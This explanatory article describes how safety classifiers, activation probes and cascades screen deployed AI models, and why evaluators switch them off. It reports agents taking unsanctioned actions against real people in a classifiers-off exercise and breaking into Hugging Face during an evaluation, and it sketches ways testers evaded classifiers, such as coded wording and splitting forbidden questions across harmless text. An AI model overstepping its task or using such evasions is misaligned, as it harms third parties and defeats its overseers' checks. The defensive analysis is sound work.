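# Input and output classifiers on deployed AI models, and why safety tests sometimes switch them off

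## The layers around a deployed model

Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI offer their AI models to the public as part of a larger system. The model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to compute an answer from a prompt. The company runs other software around the model that controls who may send prompts, inspects prompts and answers, and keeps records that staff can search later. *Safeguards* are all the measures in such a system that serve to prevent harm.

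Alignment training changes a model's weights so that it behaves as its developer intends, which includes refusing harmful requests. A screening classifier is a separate detector that runs while the model is in use and flags or blocks prompts or answers in listed categories of harm, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described the model's classifiers as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. Because the classifier is separate, the company can switch it off for a chosen customer or test without changing the model. Evaluators often ask for this because they want to know what the model can do on its own.

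### The path of a request

Suppose a hospital's network administrator reads about a security flaw in a common web server program. She asks a chatbot for a short script to test whether an attacker could use the flaw to break into the hospital's servers. Her purpose is harmless, but security people call such a request dual-use because an attacker could run the same script against someone else's servers.

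Before any classifier reads a user's message, the company checks the user's account. It may refuse access because it has banned the user, doesn't serve their country, or reserves the model for customers it has vetted. The company usually controls access, though not always alone. For example, Anthropic restored some US organizations' access to Claude Mythos 5, a model related to Fable 5 and reserved for vetted users, only after the US government approved it on June 26, 2026.

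If the administrator does security work regularly, she can apply for trusted access, an arrangement in which vetted users get a model with some classifiers lifted. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program offers qualifying security professionals reduced blocking in three tiers. Anthropic told applicants to an earlier version that they had to keep data retention on, so the users with the least blocking also left logs. Under OpenAI's arrangement, Daybreak, reduced refusals stay off after approval until the customer's administrator enables them for particular users or projects. In the Codex app, OpenAI's coding tool, the user must also turn on a toggle, and some safeguards remain active even then.

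The next layer is the input classifier, which screens the prompt. If it flags the hospital administrator's request, the system can refuse or send the request to a less capable model, known as a fallback. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes an early form of fallback for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, in which automated monitors routed high-risk traffic to the older GPT-5.2. Many of those checks initially applied to whole accounts, and an affected user could regain the stronger model by joining the trusted access programme.

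The effect of a flag can depend on where the request came from. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports how the company tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5, describes how this works for Fable 5. In the web, desktop and mobile apps, a flagged request goes to the most recent model in Anthropic's Opus line (Opus 4.8 at launch), and the user gets a notice. In the programming interface through which other companies' software calls the model, a flagged request is blocked by default, and the response states a category for the refusal. Those companies can opt in to the Opus fallback or write their own, so they partly control what happens after a flag. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), a flag can also steer the answer without stopping it, by adding instructions to the system prompt, the standing text that a model receives before the conversation.

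A request that gets through reaches the trained model, which may answer, refuse, or give part of what the user wanted. The developer determines this behavior during training, as far as training can, rather than case by case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a partial exception, in which OpenAI trained a second, stricter refusal boundary into its flagship model and can enable it for accounts it assesses as higher risk. The account check can therefore change how the model itself responds.

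A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give answers that its safeguards should withhold. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a domain. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) treats universal jailbreaks as the main danger because the company expects that a novice trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, more than a jailbreak that works only once could provide.

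The developer controls all of the output screening, which checks what the model produces. An output classifier reads the answer alone, while an exchange classifier reads the answer together with its prompt. Anthropic moved to exchange classifiers after testers got models to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", which looks innocent without the prompt. For some higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI also runs activation probes, small detectors that read the model's internal activations instead of its text. When a probe fires, the system pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue.

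Astra has another monitor that looks for signs that an agent, a model that works through a task with tools, is acting outside the user's instructions. It reviews the agent's actions and chain of thought (the model's written reasoning) and can pause or end the conversation. It runs while the agent works, and OpenAI acknowledges that a harmful action can occur before the monitor intervenes.

The last layer is the review of logs. Anthropic keeps all traffic on models of Fable 5's class for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that spread over many requests. As Anthropic noted in 2025, later review can use slower and more powerful classifiers than live screening because nobody is waiting for an answer. It cannot take back an answer that has already gone out, but the company can close the account, which stops the next request at the first gate. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers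 using Claude for possible bioweapon research* relays one such case from 2026, in which the users had hidden their location and the purpose of their work. Anthropic did not know whether they meant to build a weapon.

All these layers, however well they work, protect only the access routes on which the company runs them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic first deployed models with blocking classifiers for biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 it ran none of them on its human feedback platforms, where people converse with models to produce training data. Roughly 50,000 people had access to the models through these platforms without the classifiers, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

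### False positives, misses and the threshold

The hospital administrator's script is the sort of harmless request that a classifier might flag by mistake, an error called a false positive. A miss is a harmful request that the classifier lets through. A typical classifier scores each request, and the company picks a decision threshold, the score at which a request is flagged. The counts below are invented and assume 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful.

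| Threshold | Harmful, flagged | Harmful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (strict about flagging) | 60 | 40 | 100 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 1,000 | 92% |
| 0.2 (quick to flag) | 97 | 3 | 5,000 | 98% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 catches 12 more harmful requests and flags 4,000 more harmless ones. Because harmful requests are rare, most flags are false in every row, even the top one, where the classifier flags only about one in a thousand harmless requests.

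The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A fallback makes a false positive less harmful, because the user still gets an answer from a fairly good model, and so the company can flag more. Anthropic tuned Fable 5's classifiers cautiously to release the model sooner, and reported that they triggered on average in less than 5% of sessions. This figure counts every session with a flag, correct or not, so it isn't a false positive rate. It also doesn't measure misses, which go unrecorded unless a later review finds them.

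The company also decides what the classifier should flag. At launch, Fable 5 fell back on most requests related to biology and chemistry, harmless or not, because Anthropic had defined the category that broadly. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August 2026 update cut the biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. For the next version, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a 60% reduction in cybersecurity false positives, partly because Anthropic now lets users find software vulnerabilities with the model, though still not develop exploits for them. A fall in false positives can therefore come from a more accurate detector or from a decision to permit more, and the percentage alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

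### Three configurations of one model

Reports on AI safety tests use one model's name for results from at least three different things, and readers (and sometimes headline writers) treat them as the same.

An ordinary customer gets the full product, such as Fable 5, with alignment training in the weights and every other layer running. If the hospital administrator sent Fable 5 her question, the cyber classifiers would probably flag it, because Anthropic designed them to cover dual-use work. Her request would then go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic recommends Opus 4.8 with verified access for uses like hers.

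In a classifiers-off test, evaluators disable the released model's screening classifiers but leave its alignment training intact. Anthropic ran its reported cyber evaluations this way on Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5. It calls this setup "safeguards off", although the training that teaches the model to refuse was still in place. In such a test, the administrator's question would go straight to the model, which would probably write the script, perhaps with a warning to run it only on the hospital's own machines.

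A helpful-only model is a version built for testing, without the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. It would also write the script, most likely with no warning, and on her question it would be hard to tell from the released model with its classifiers off. The two would respond differently to a malicious request. If someone asked for a script to break into a specific hospital and a way to hide the intrusion, the released model should refuse because of its training, even with no classifier running, while the helpful-only model would generally comply.

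All three appear in the same system card. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version for its biological and chemical red teaming (testing in which experts try to draw out harmful help), the final Mythos 5 for the cyber evaluations, and Fable 5 where it wanted to match what the public would get. It did not directly compare the helpful-only version with the final model, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. On a small fraction of harmful or dual-use biology tasks, the helpful-only version still showed some tendency to consider refusing or to underperform.

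Trusted access turns off some classifiers and leaves others on, so it falls between the full product and the classifiers-off test. Under the programme Anthropic planned at launch, a biology researcher would get the model without its biology and chemistry classifiers but with its cyber classifiers still on.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cyber exercise with open internet access and the developers' cyber classifiers deliberately switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* records that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, and that 17 of the 19 actions came from Mythos 5. AISI stresses that the models are not available to the public under these conditions.

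If a model does something dangerous in a test with its classifiers off, whatever in the model led to the behaviour is also in the product, because the product contains the same weights. The product's other layers then have to catch the behaviour, and the test cannot show whether they would. That depends on whether a classifier covers that kind of act and would fire before the act took effect. Developers do make claims about this. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI retrospectively tested its production safeguards and concluded that they would have prevented the incident. OpenAI was judging its own product, but this is the right kind of claim to check because it concerns whether the safeguards would have worked.

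How closely a test with classifiers off matches the deployed product depends partly on the customer. Anthropic writes that its cyber results with safeguards off reflect the capabilities available to people with access to Mythos 5 for cybersecurity. For those customers, such a test comes close to testing the product itself.

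## How screening classifiers are built and run

Anthropic trains language models to screen for chemical weapons content, because a list of forbidden words would block chemistry students and miss anyone who chose other words. In January 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues) described Anthropic's first system of this kind. A year later, Anthropic published a redesign that uses much less compute, and Claude Fable 5's cyber safeguards follow the redesign.

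### From written rules to training examples

Building a classifier starts with a constitution, a document that lists in plain language what the classifier should flag and what it should let through. (Anthropic also uses the word for a different document, which sets out how Claude should behave.) The published example covers chemical weapons. The section on harmful content lists the steps from acquiring to delivering any Schedule 1 chemical, the class that the Chemical Weapons Convention controls most strictly. It also lists ways to evade export controls and suppliers' checks on orders. The section on harmless content lists topics such as the chemistry of cooking, fireworks and batteries.

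The harmless part also contains a column of crimes, including creating ransomware, hacking into hospitals and running a Ponzi scheme. The classifier's only job is to detect chemical weapons, so it is trained to pass a request to hack a hospital, which some other safeguard has to catch. A statement that a model ran "with classifiers on" therefore means little unless the reader knows which categories they covered.

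Next, a helpful-only model writes prompts for every category in the constitution, then harmful and harmless answers to them. An ordinary model would refuse to write much of this. The helpful-only model still sometimes refuses, so another model filters out the refusals. Sharma and colleagues found that leaving them in can make the classifier worse.

The researchers then multiply the examples, a step called augmentation. They translate and paraphrase them, change the system prompt around them, and wrap them in known jailbreaks, sometimes several at once. Each variant keeps its original label, since a forbidden question about nerve agents is still forbidden in Portuguese. They also give the helpful-only model descriptions of jailbreak techniques and have it produce new attacks, including long ones that run over many turns. Training on poor attacks can do more harm than good, so the researchers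 recommend keeping only those that draw a harmful answer from a helpful-only model. Finally, they add a large pool of ordinary harmless text from contractors, not from users' conversations.

The main advantage of this method is speed. When staff find a new danger or a weakness in the classifier, they can edit the rules and generate new data without collecting examples by hand. The drawback is that synthetic prompts differ from what people actually type. Anthropic's researchers list more representative data as a likely improvement.

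### Scoring an answer as it streams

The first system had an input classifier and an output classifier, both made by fine-tuning (training further) a small language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The input classifier, the simpler of the two, received the user's whole prompt in a template that described the task, and gave its verdict as a single token (a word or piece of a word). It was also trained on prompts that set up a code between user and model, because a coded answer could get past the output classifier.

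Screening output is harder than screening input because chat products show an answer while the model is still writing it. If the classifier scored only finished answers, users would either have to wait for the whole answer or read any harmful part before it was scored. The classifier therefore produces a new score at every token. The researchers added a small layer, called a linear value head, to the language model. It turns the model's internal state at each token into a probability that the complete answer is harmful.

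Suppose an answer has *n* tokens. Let *y* be 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and let *p*ₖ be the classifier's probability after the first *k* tokens. Training adjusts the classifier's weights to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = λ · NTP + BCE(*y*, *p*₁) + BCE(*y*, *p*₂) + … + BCE(*y*, *p*ₙ)

NTP is the loss for predicting the next token, a language model's ordinary task. It acts as a regulariser, which keeps the classifier from fitting the labels too narrowly, and the constant λ sets its weight. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a standard penalty for a wrong probability. For a harmful answer it equals −log *p*, so a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1 and a score of 0.1 gives 2.3. For a harmless answer it equals −log(1 − *p*), which reverses the two penalties. Since every *p*ₖ has the same target, the classifier learns to predict from the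 opening of an answer whether the whole answer will be harmful.

There are two natural ways to compute *p*ₖ. One takes the value head's score at token *k* directly, which makes training stable because every token contributes. The other takes the highest score so far, which matches real use better: once the system has stopped an answer, a reassuring score later on can't bring it back. The highest-score version worked better but could make training unstable, since only the highest-scoring token then affects the weights. The researchers blended the two:

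*p*ₖ = (1 − ω) · (score at token *k*) + ω · (highest score up to token *k*)

The weight ω starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1, which it reaches three-quarters of the way through training.

In use, the system blocks the answer and stops the stream if the score at any token exceeds the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 0.6 and invented scores of 0.05, 0.20, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.70, the answer would stop at the fifth token.

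Sharma and colleagues set the thresholds by trying many combinations for the two classifiers and keeping the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false positives. The classifiers could add at most half a percentage point of false positives on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use. The limits were around 5% on single-turn WildChat prompts and on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

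Stopping an answer only helps if it happens before the dangerous part. To check this, the researchers took 10,000 answers that jailbreak attempts had produced. If the output classifier blocked an answer, they cut it at the token where it would have stopped. Another language model then judged what was left and found harmful content in 117 of the shortened answers, or 1.17% of the attempts. The surrounding software also has to stop the answer when the classifier flags it. During a public attack test, a bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer.

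The two classifiers added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of running the guarded model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers based this estimate on 1,000 real exchanges and Anthropic's own prices per token. The average prompt in the sample, including everything the model had to read, was 19,323 tokens long, and the average answer was 607. Prompts, nearly all of them harmless, therefore made up about 97% of the text the classifiers read and accounted for most of the added cost.

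### One classifier for both sides of the conversation

Testers found two ways to get past classifiers that scored prompts and answers separately, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). One was to disguise the answer, for example by using "food flavorings" to mean chemical reagents. The other was to split a forbidden question into pieces, scatter them through something harmless, such as the functions of a computer program, and have the model reassemble the question and answer it. No single piece of such a prompt looks harmful to an input classifier.

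An exchange classifier closes much of this gap. It first reads the prompt alone, then scores the answer together with the prompt, in batches of tokens as the model writes. Cunningham and colleagues ran their input classifier on whole exchanges without any special training. In human attack tests, it had fewer than half as many serious weaknesses per attempt as separate input and output classifiers, but it took 50% more compute to run because a fairly large classifier now read the answers as well.

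To reduce computation, the researchers built a cascade. A small classifier reads all traffic and sends whatever it flags to a larger one, which decides whether to block it. Because a flag from the small classifier leads only to a second reading, the researchers could set its threshold low and accept many false alarms. The threshold also has to be low, because the larger classifier never checks exchanges that the small one does not flag.

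In the first version of the cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the large one and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. This cut the exchange classifier's compute by a factor of 5.4. Most of the saving came from the newer large classifier, which by itself already used a third as much compute as the older one. The small classifier accounted for about 77% of the new total because it still had to read everything.

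### Activation probes

The redesign removed this extra computation by reusing what the guarded model already computes. As a model processes text, it computes a long list of internal numbers, called activations, for each token. A probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The sum is a score called a logit, where zero means even odds of harm and a higher number means harm is more likely. A standard function turns the logit into a probability.

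Running a probe takes very little computing. Cunningham and colleagues count about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. A separate classifier with four billion weights would need about eight billion operations per token, some 20,000 times as many.

When a probe is trained to score text as it streams, the same harmless opening can appear in exchanges with opposite labels, a problem that the 2025 loss handled crudely. For example, two exchanges might share a harmless first paragraph, after which one turns to nerve agents and is labelled harmful, while the other turns to fertiliser and is labelled harmless. The loss then pushes the score towards 0.5 at every token of the shared paragraph, where the correct score would be close to zero.

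The researchers fixed this by weighting the loss at each token by the exponential of its logit, so that training concentrates on the tokens the probe scores as most harmful. In another invented example, a harmful exchange has logits of −4, −4 and 3 at three tokens. With equal weights, the average loss would be 2.7, almost all of it from scoring the harmless opening as harmless. With the exponential weighting, the last token gets 99.8% of the weight and the loss falls to about 0.06. The same logits in a harmless exchange would give a loss of about 3, because the probe would have stopped a harmless answer at the third token. The weighting therefore penalizes false alarms heavily while adding almost no penalty for low scores on the harmless opening of a harmful exchange.

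They also averaged the logits over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word couldn't trigger a flag. In use, a running average that gives recent tokens more weight has the same effect and needs less memory. Probes trained with both changes did better than probes trained with either one alone, and reading all of the model's layers worked better than reading a few.

On recorded jailbreaks, the best probe performed nearly as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The two also made different mistakes. Their scores on jailbreak attempts agreed less closely than those of two ordinary classifiers, and averaging the two caught more attacks than either caught alone. The researchers chose the weights for this average on the same data they used to report the result, which slightly inflates it, but equal weights did nearly as well.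 Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal representations than its final output. That may be true, but the probe's different mistakes don't show that it is harder to fool.

In the final design, the probe scores every exchange and passes anything above a threshold to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The probe's score still counts after that:

final logit = 0.55 · (probe's logit) + 0.45 · (classifier's logit)

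Suppose the system blocks an answer when the total score is above zero, and the probe gives 2. If the classifier gives −3, the total is −0.25 and the answer continues. If it gives −2, the total is 0.2 and the system blocks the answer. The classifier can therefore override a high probe score only when its own score is negative enough.

### What the cascade costs

The average compute a cascade uses is the first stage's compute plus the second stage's compute multiplied by the share of traffic escalated. For example, suppose the system passes 5% of traffic to a classifier that uses 24% as much compute as generating the answer, roughly what the 2025 pair used. On average, the second stage then adds 0.05 × 24% = 1.2% to the compute for generating an answer, on top of whatever the first stage uses.

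The 5% is a round number. When Cunningham and colleagues ran the final design in shadow mode, scoring a month of real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without affecting what users saw, the probe escalated about 5.5%, which would make the sum 1.3%. Anthropic puts the total added cost at roughly 1% for traffic on another model, Claude Opus 4.0. The estimates needn't match exactly, because the second stage is no longer the 2025 pair and the percentage depends on how expensive the guarded model is to run.

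The paper compares its own designs on a different scale, where 100 is the compute used by its version of the separate input and output classifiers.

| Design | What reads the traffic | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Input classifier on all prompts, output classifier on all answers | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | One larger classifier on everything | 150 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | Small classifier on everything, large one on about 10% | 27.8 |
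| Probe and classifier | Probe on everything, classifier on about 5.5% | 3.5 |

The bottom row shows how little compute the probe uses. In the cascade of two classifiers, the large one processed 10% of traffic and accounted for about 23% of the 27.8-point compute overhead, or 6.4 points. At 5.5% of traffic, it would account for 3.5 points. That equals the final design's total overhead, so the probe's share is zero to one decimal place.

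These averages depend on ordinary traffic, in which few exchanges look suspicious. A company that sells security software might have half of its requests escalated, and the second stage would then add 12% overhead on the illustrative figures. If Anthropic lowered the probe's threshold to catch more attacks, the overhead would rise for everyone.

### How Fable 5 screens cyber requests

Claude Fable 5 uses this kind of cascade against cyber misuse. According to Anthropic, a probe screens all traffic and escalates what it flags to a trained language model, and the system then combines the outputs of both. The company made the training data somewhat differently from the chemical weapons set. It started with exchanges that broke its cyber rules, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks it worried about most, and kept adding attacks from its automated red-teaming systems. It gave extra weight to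 long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because those would allow large-scale abuse.

If the combined score for the hospital administrator's test script is too high, the apps switch to Opus 4.8, while the programming interface blocks the request by default. Developers can opt in to automatic fallback instead, and the response then records the switch. On some of Anthropic's other interfaces, developers can't turn fallback off.

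Opus 4.8 has cyber safeguards of its own, though less restrictive ones, so a fallback doesn't take the request out of screening altogether.

When a model works as an agent, a classifier may not flag a task until many turns in. Anthropic ran Fable 5's safeguards on ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to turn known flaws in a browser's code into working attacks, and the safeguards triggered after 27 turns on average. If the system then falls back to a weaker model, the stronger one has already done some of the work.

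Besides cyber, Fable 5 has new classifiers for biology and chemistry, for distillation (collecting a model's answers to train a rival), and for work on frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models. Anthropic changed the AI development classifier within two days of launch so that it triggers a fallback like the others. The older classifiers that block help with chemical and biological weapons are still in place.

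A practical disadvantage of probes is that each new model needs a new one, because a probe's weights fit the activations of one model. When Anthropic ran a public attack contest with Opus 4.8 standing in for Fable 5, it could reuse the language model classifier but had to train another probe on the same data. Someone who builds software on a closed model can't use a probe, because the model's developer doesn't give them the activations.

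### Cascades at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI also screens for biological misuse in two tiers. Anthropic's first tier detects harm, but OpenAI's is a fast classifier that determines only whether content relates to biology, according to an OpenAI description quoted by Cunningham and colleagues. If it does, the content goes through a second classification that uses more compute.

A topic is easier to recognise than an intention. A user can't get past a topic filter just by sounding innocent, though they could still do so by hiding the topic in a code or a riddle. The filter also sends every student's question about cell division to the tier that uses more compute, which is practical as long as biology makes up a small part of all traffic. This approach would work less well for cyber misuse, because much of what people do with coding models touches on security.

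OpenAI now also uses activation classifiers to screen for cyber misuse. It added them with GPT-5.6, the model before GPT-6 Astra, and also extended its coverage of the universal jailbreaks that its automated attacks had found. When one of Astra's probes fires, a separate check follows, so the two stages are effectively a cascade. OpenAI has also improved how its safeguards handle context from several conversations, and it monitors more of that context for users it considers high-risk. This matters because someone can split an attack across a dozen chats that each look harmless to a classifier that reads one exchange at a time.

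Astra's monitor for agents that overstep their instructions is a separate set of classifiers. When it pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. OpenAI's account of these safeguards doesn't include an escalation rate or a training objective, which a cost estimate like the one for Anthropic's system would need.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper from Google, describes small classifiers, called probes, trained on activations from a middle layer of the model. It reports that they outperform a language model used as a classifier, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google's cascade accepts the probe's decision when its score is very high or very low, and sends only the cases in between to a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. About 8% of cases went to the language model, and the cascade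 made fewer errors than either method alone, though the error bars were wide. Unlike Anthropic's design, which checks every high score a second time, Google's doesn't check the probe's most confident decisions, so any mistakes among them go uncorrected.

Adding a short instruction to the end of the input may improve probes further with little extra computation. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) tested instructions that have the model classify the input, then read the activations. This consistently improved detection on test sets not used in the probe's training. Even an instruction to choose between "A" and "B", without saying what they stood for, helped the probe rank malicious inputs above harmless ones more accurately. Naming the real criterion helped when false positives had to be very rare, as they must be for a deployed classifier. The experiments used only single prompts, so they don't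 show whether the method would help with the long agent tasks that Anthropic worries about most.

### A guard model anyone can download

Companies that can't build their own classifiers can run a ready-made one with public weights, usually called a guard model. Llama Guard, an influential early example from 2023, sorts prompts and answers into risk categories. Successors such as WildGuard and Qwen3Guard added training against adversarial prompts, support for more languages, and the ability to score answers as they are generated.

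*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report from Astroware AI, applies the constitution method to an open guard model. The company released two versions in July 2026, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion weights, both built on Alibaba's open Qwen3.5 models. Both screen only inputs, so they would miss a harmful answer to an innocent-looking prompt.

HaloGuard's constitution is far broader than Anthropic's chemical weapons example, with 46 policies divided into 2,940 subcategories. To keep the classifier from relying on keywords, the developers generated harmless counterparts for each harmful subcategory, with the same topic and alarming vocabulary but a different purpose. A request to break into a server, for example, might be paired with a question about how to defend one. They also included each of 46 languages in both the harmful and the harmless examples so that the classifier wouldn't learn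 to associate foreign languages with attacks. Anthropic's method uses translation too, but as one of several ways to vary an example.

On average across seven public test sets, the smaller version missed 9.5% of harmful prompts and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flags that are correct, was 90.9 out of 100. Astroware reports that this was higher than the score of every other open guard it tested, including some thirty times larger. These are the developer's own measurements, and it attributes most of the apparent misses to wrong labels in the test sets.

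An F1 score also depends heavily on the share of prompts that are harmful. If the same error rates held for 100,000 requests, 100 of them harmful, HaloGuard would catch about 90 of the harmful requests and flag about 4,300 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its flags would be correct. It would probably raise fewer false alarms on real traffic, because test sets contain many harmless prompts chosen because they look dangerous. Even so, a company that let it block requests on its own would turn away many ordinary users. It would make more sense as the first stage of a cascade, where a false alarm only leads to a second check.

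## How classifiers differ from alignment training, and what stacking them can achieve

Suppose someone asks Claude Fable 5 how to make a nerve agent. The classifiers should block the request, and if they miss it, the model's alignment training should make it refuse. Running both helps only when an attack that gets past one fails against the other. How often that happens depends on how differently the two work.

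### Training and screening compared

Alignment training happens before release. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that this relies on raters recognising good answers and on the second model predicting their preferences accurately. A variant replaces some or all raters with an AI that follows written principles. At several stages of training, Anthropic uses a constitution that describes how Claude should behave, and Claude itself writes training conversations and ranks possible answers. According to Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, the document's content directly shapes Claude's behaviour.

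Alignment training leaves the model with tendencies spread across its weights, with no separate part that someone could switch off. A classifier is a separate part, which explains most of the differences below.

| | Alignment training | Screening classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Where it acts | In the model's weights | In separate software that checks each exchange |
| What it has to go on | Everything the model has in front of it, including tool results and its own reasoning | The prompt, the answer or both; for a probe, the model's activations |
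| Which harms it covers | Any, in principle, including harms nobody listed | The categories in its written rules |
| How fast the developer can change it | Slowly, through more training and new tests of the whole model | Quickly, by moving a threshold or retraining a small model on new rules |
| Who can lift it | The developer, by training another version; anyone with the weights, by fine-tuning | The developer, for a chosen customer or test |
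| Whether it survives theft or release of the weights | Yes, until someone trains it away | No, because it stays on the company's servers |

A jailbreak can get past either layer for a while, but it doesn't remove the layer for anyone else.

Anthropic can offer the same weights as both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by lifting classifiers for chosen customers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers would get Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted. If the refusals came only from training, Anthropic would have to train and test a separate model for this group.

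Someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals trained into them. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, likewise write that fine-tuning can remove alignment from models with public weights as well as add it. So neither classifiers nor alignment training offers lasting protection against a capable person who holds the weights.

### Harms that nobody listed

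A developer can write a classifier's rules only for harms that someone can describe in advance. Chemical weapons suit this well because the steps to make one are known and a trained reader can usually recognise them.

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space on a company's server. The agent might delete old log files or the only backup. The two commands could look almost identical, and whether one is harmful depends on what else is on the server and what the user would have wanted. The user asked for nothing harmful, so the input classifier has nothing to flag. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that involves no tools, in which a plan to cut a business's costs subtly recommends excluding clients with certain characteristics.

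No one could list every such act, so training has to give the model general habits, such as staying within its task and asking before doing something irreversible, that carry over to situations the developer didn't foresee. These habits matter most when evaluators switch the classifiers off, as AISI did in its July 2026 cyber exercise.

Companies can also screen some of an agent's actions, as OpenAI does with its monitor for Astra. Other systems use a gate that checks each action before it runs, since an agent can delete a production database in a single call (Yang, 2026, *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*). A gate works best on commands that are dangerous almost anywhere. To catch an ordinary command that is harmful only where the agent is running it, a gate needs much of the agent's context and the judgement to use it.

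### What three layers let through

Suppose a system has three layers, each of which misses 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, getting past one layer makes an attack no more likely to get past the next, and the chances multiply:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that 2% of attacks defeat all three layers, perhaps because they use a code that none of the layers can read. Each layer still misses 10% overall, so a company that tested the layers one at a time would get the same results as before. Let *q* be each layer's miss rate on the other 98% of attacks. Then:

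0.02 + 0.98*q* = 0.10, so *q* = 0.08 / 0.98 ≈ 0.0816

If the layers miss these other attacks independently, the share of all attacks that gets through is:

0.02 + 0.98*q*³ ≈ 0.02 + 0.0005 = 0.0205, or 2.05%

That is about twenty times the independent figure, and almost all of it comes from the shared 2%. Reliability engineers measure this weakness with the beta factor, the chance that when one component fails, a common cause makes the others fail too. Here the factor is 0.02 / 0.10, or 0.2.

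A fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the total only to 2.004%. A worse layer with a different weakness, which missed 20% of attacks overall but caught half of those that exploit the shared weakness, would lower it to about 1.01%. For this reason, Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique that fails in different conditions to one that fails less often. They also calculate that ten layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, and once in ten if they were perfectly correlated.

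For two layers there is an exact formula, which Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, use to state when stacking pays. If the miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the correlation between the misses is ρ, then:

share that both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ · √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks, a correlation of 0.5 between their misses raises the joint miss rate from 1% to 5.5% (0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09). The second layer is still worth having because it stops 4.5 of every 10 attacks that the first one misses, though it would stop 9 if the misses were independent.

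### What makes layers fail together

Yang tested how closely the miss rate of stacked layers matches the product of their individual miss rates, using 1,119 labelled agent actions, of which a safeguard should have blocked 560. One layer was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in text, and the others were language models acting as judges. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions they should have blocked, and one judge missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, both would have missed about 1.4% of those actions, close to the 1.3% that both did miss. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent, but both missed 5.2%.

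The equivalent number of independent layers is the *n* that solves 0.105ⁿ = 0.052, which is about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of an independent layer. Those two judges came from the same company, but pairing judges from different companies brought no clear improvement.

The rules did well because they work completely differently from the judge, but they missed 53% of a set of cloud and infrastructure actions they weren't written for. Even an independent layer can let through half of what the other layer misses. The rules and the judge also had only seven misses in common, too few to establish independence, and nobody in the experiment adapted attacks to the layers. An attacker who knew the rules could word a command so that none of them matched.

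Some attacks are harder to detect than others, so any two detectors will fail together to some extent. Alotaibi and Ahmed found a related effect when they attacked seven safeguards around a small open model. Most shared failures among the six weaker safeguards occurred because some harmful content was easier to get out of the model than other content. Accounting for this removed 71% of the correlation between the safeguards' failures. On a model with stronger alignment it removed only 34%, so the 71% figure can't be applied to a product like Fable 5.

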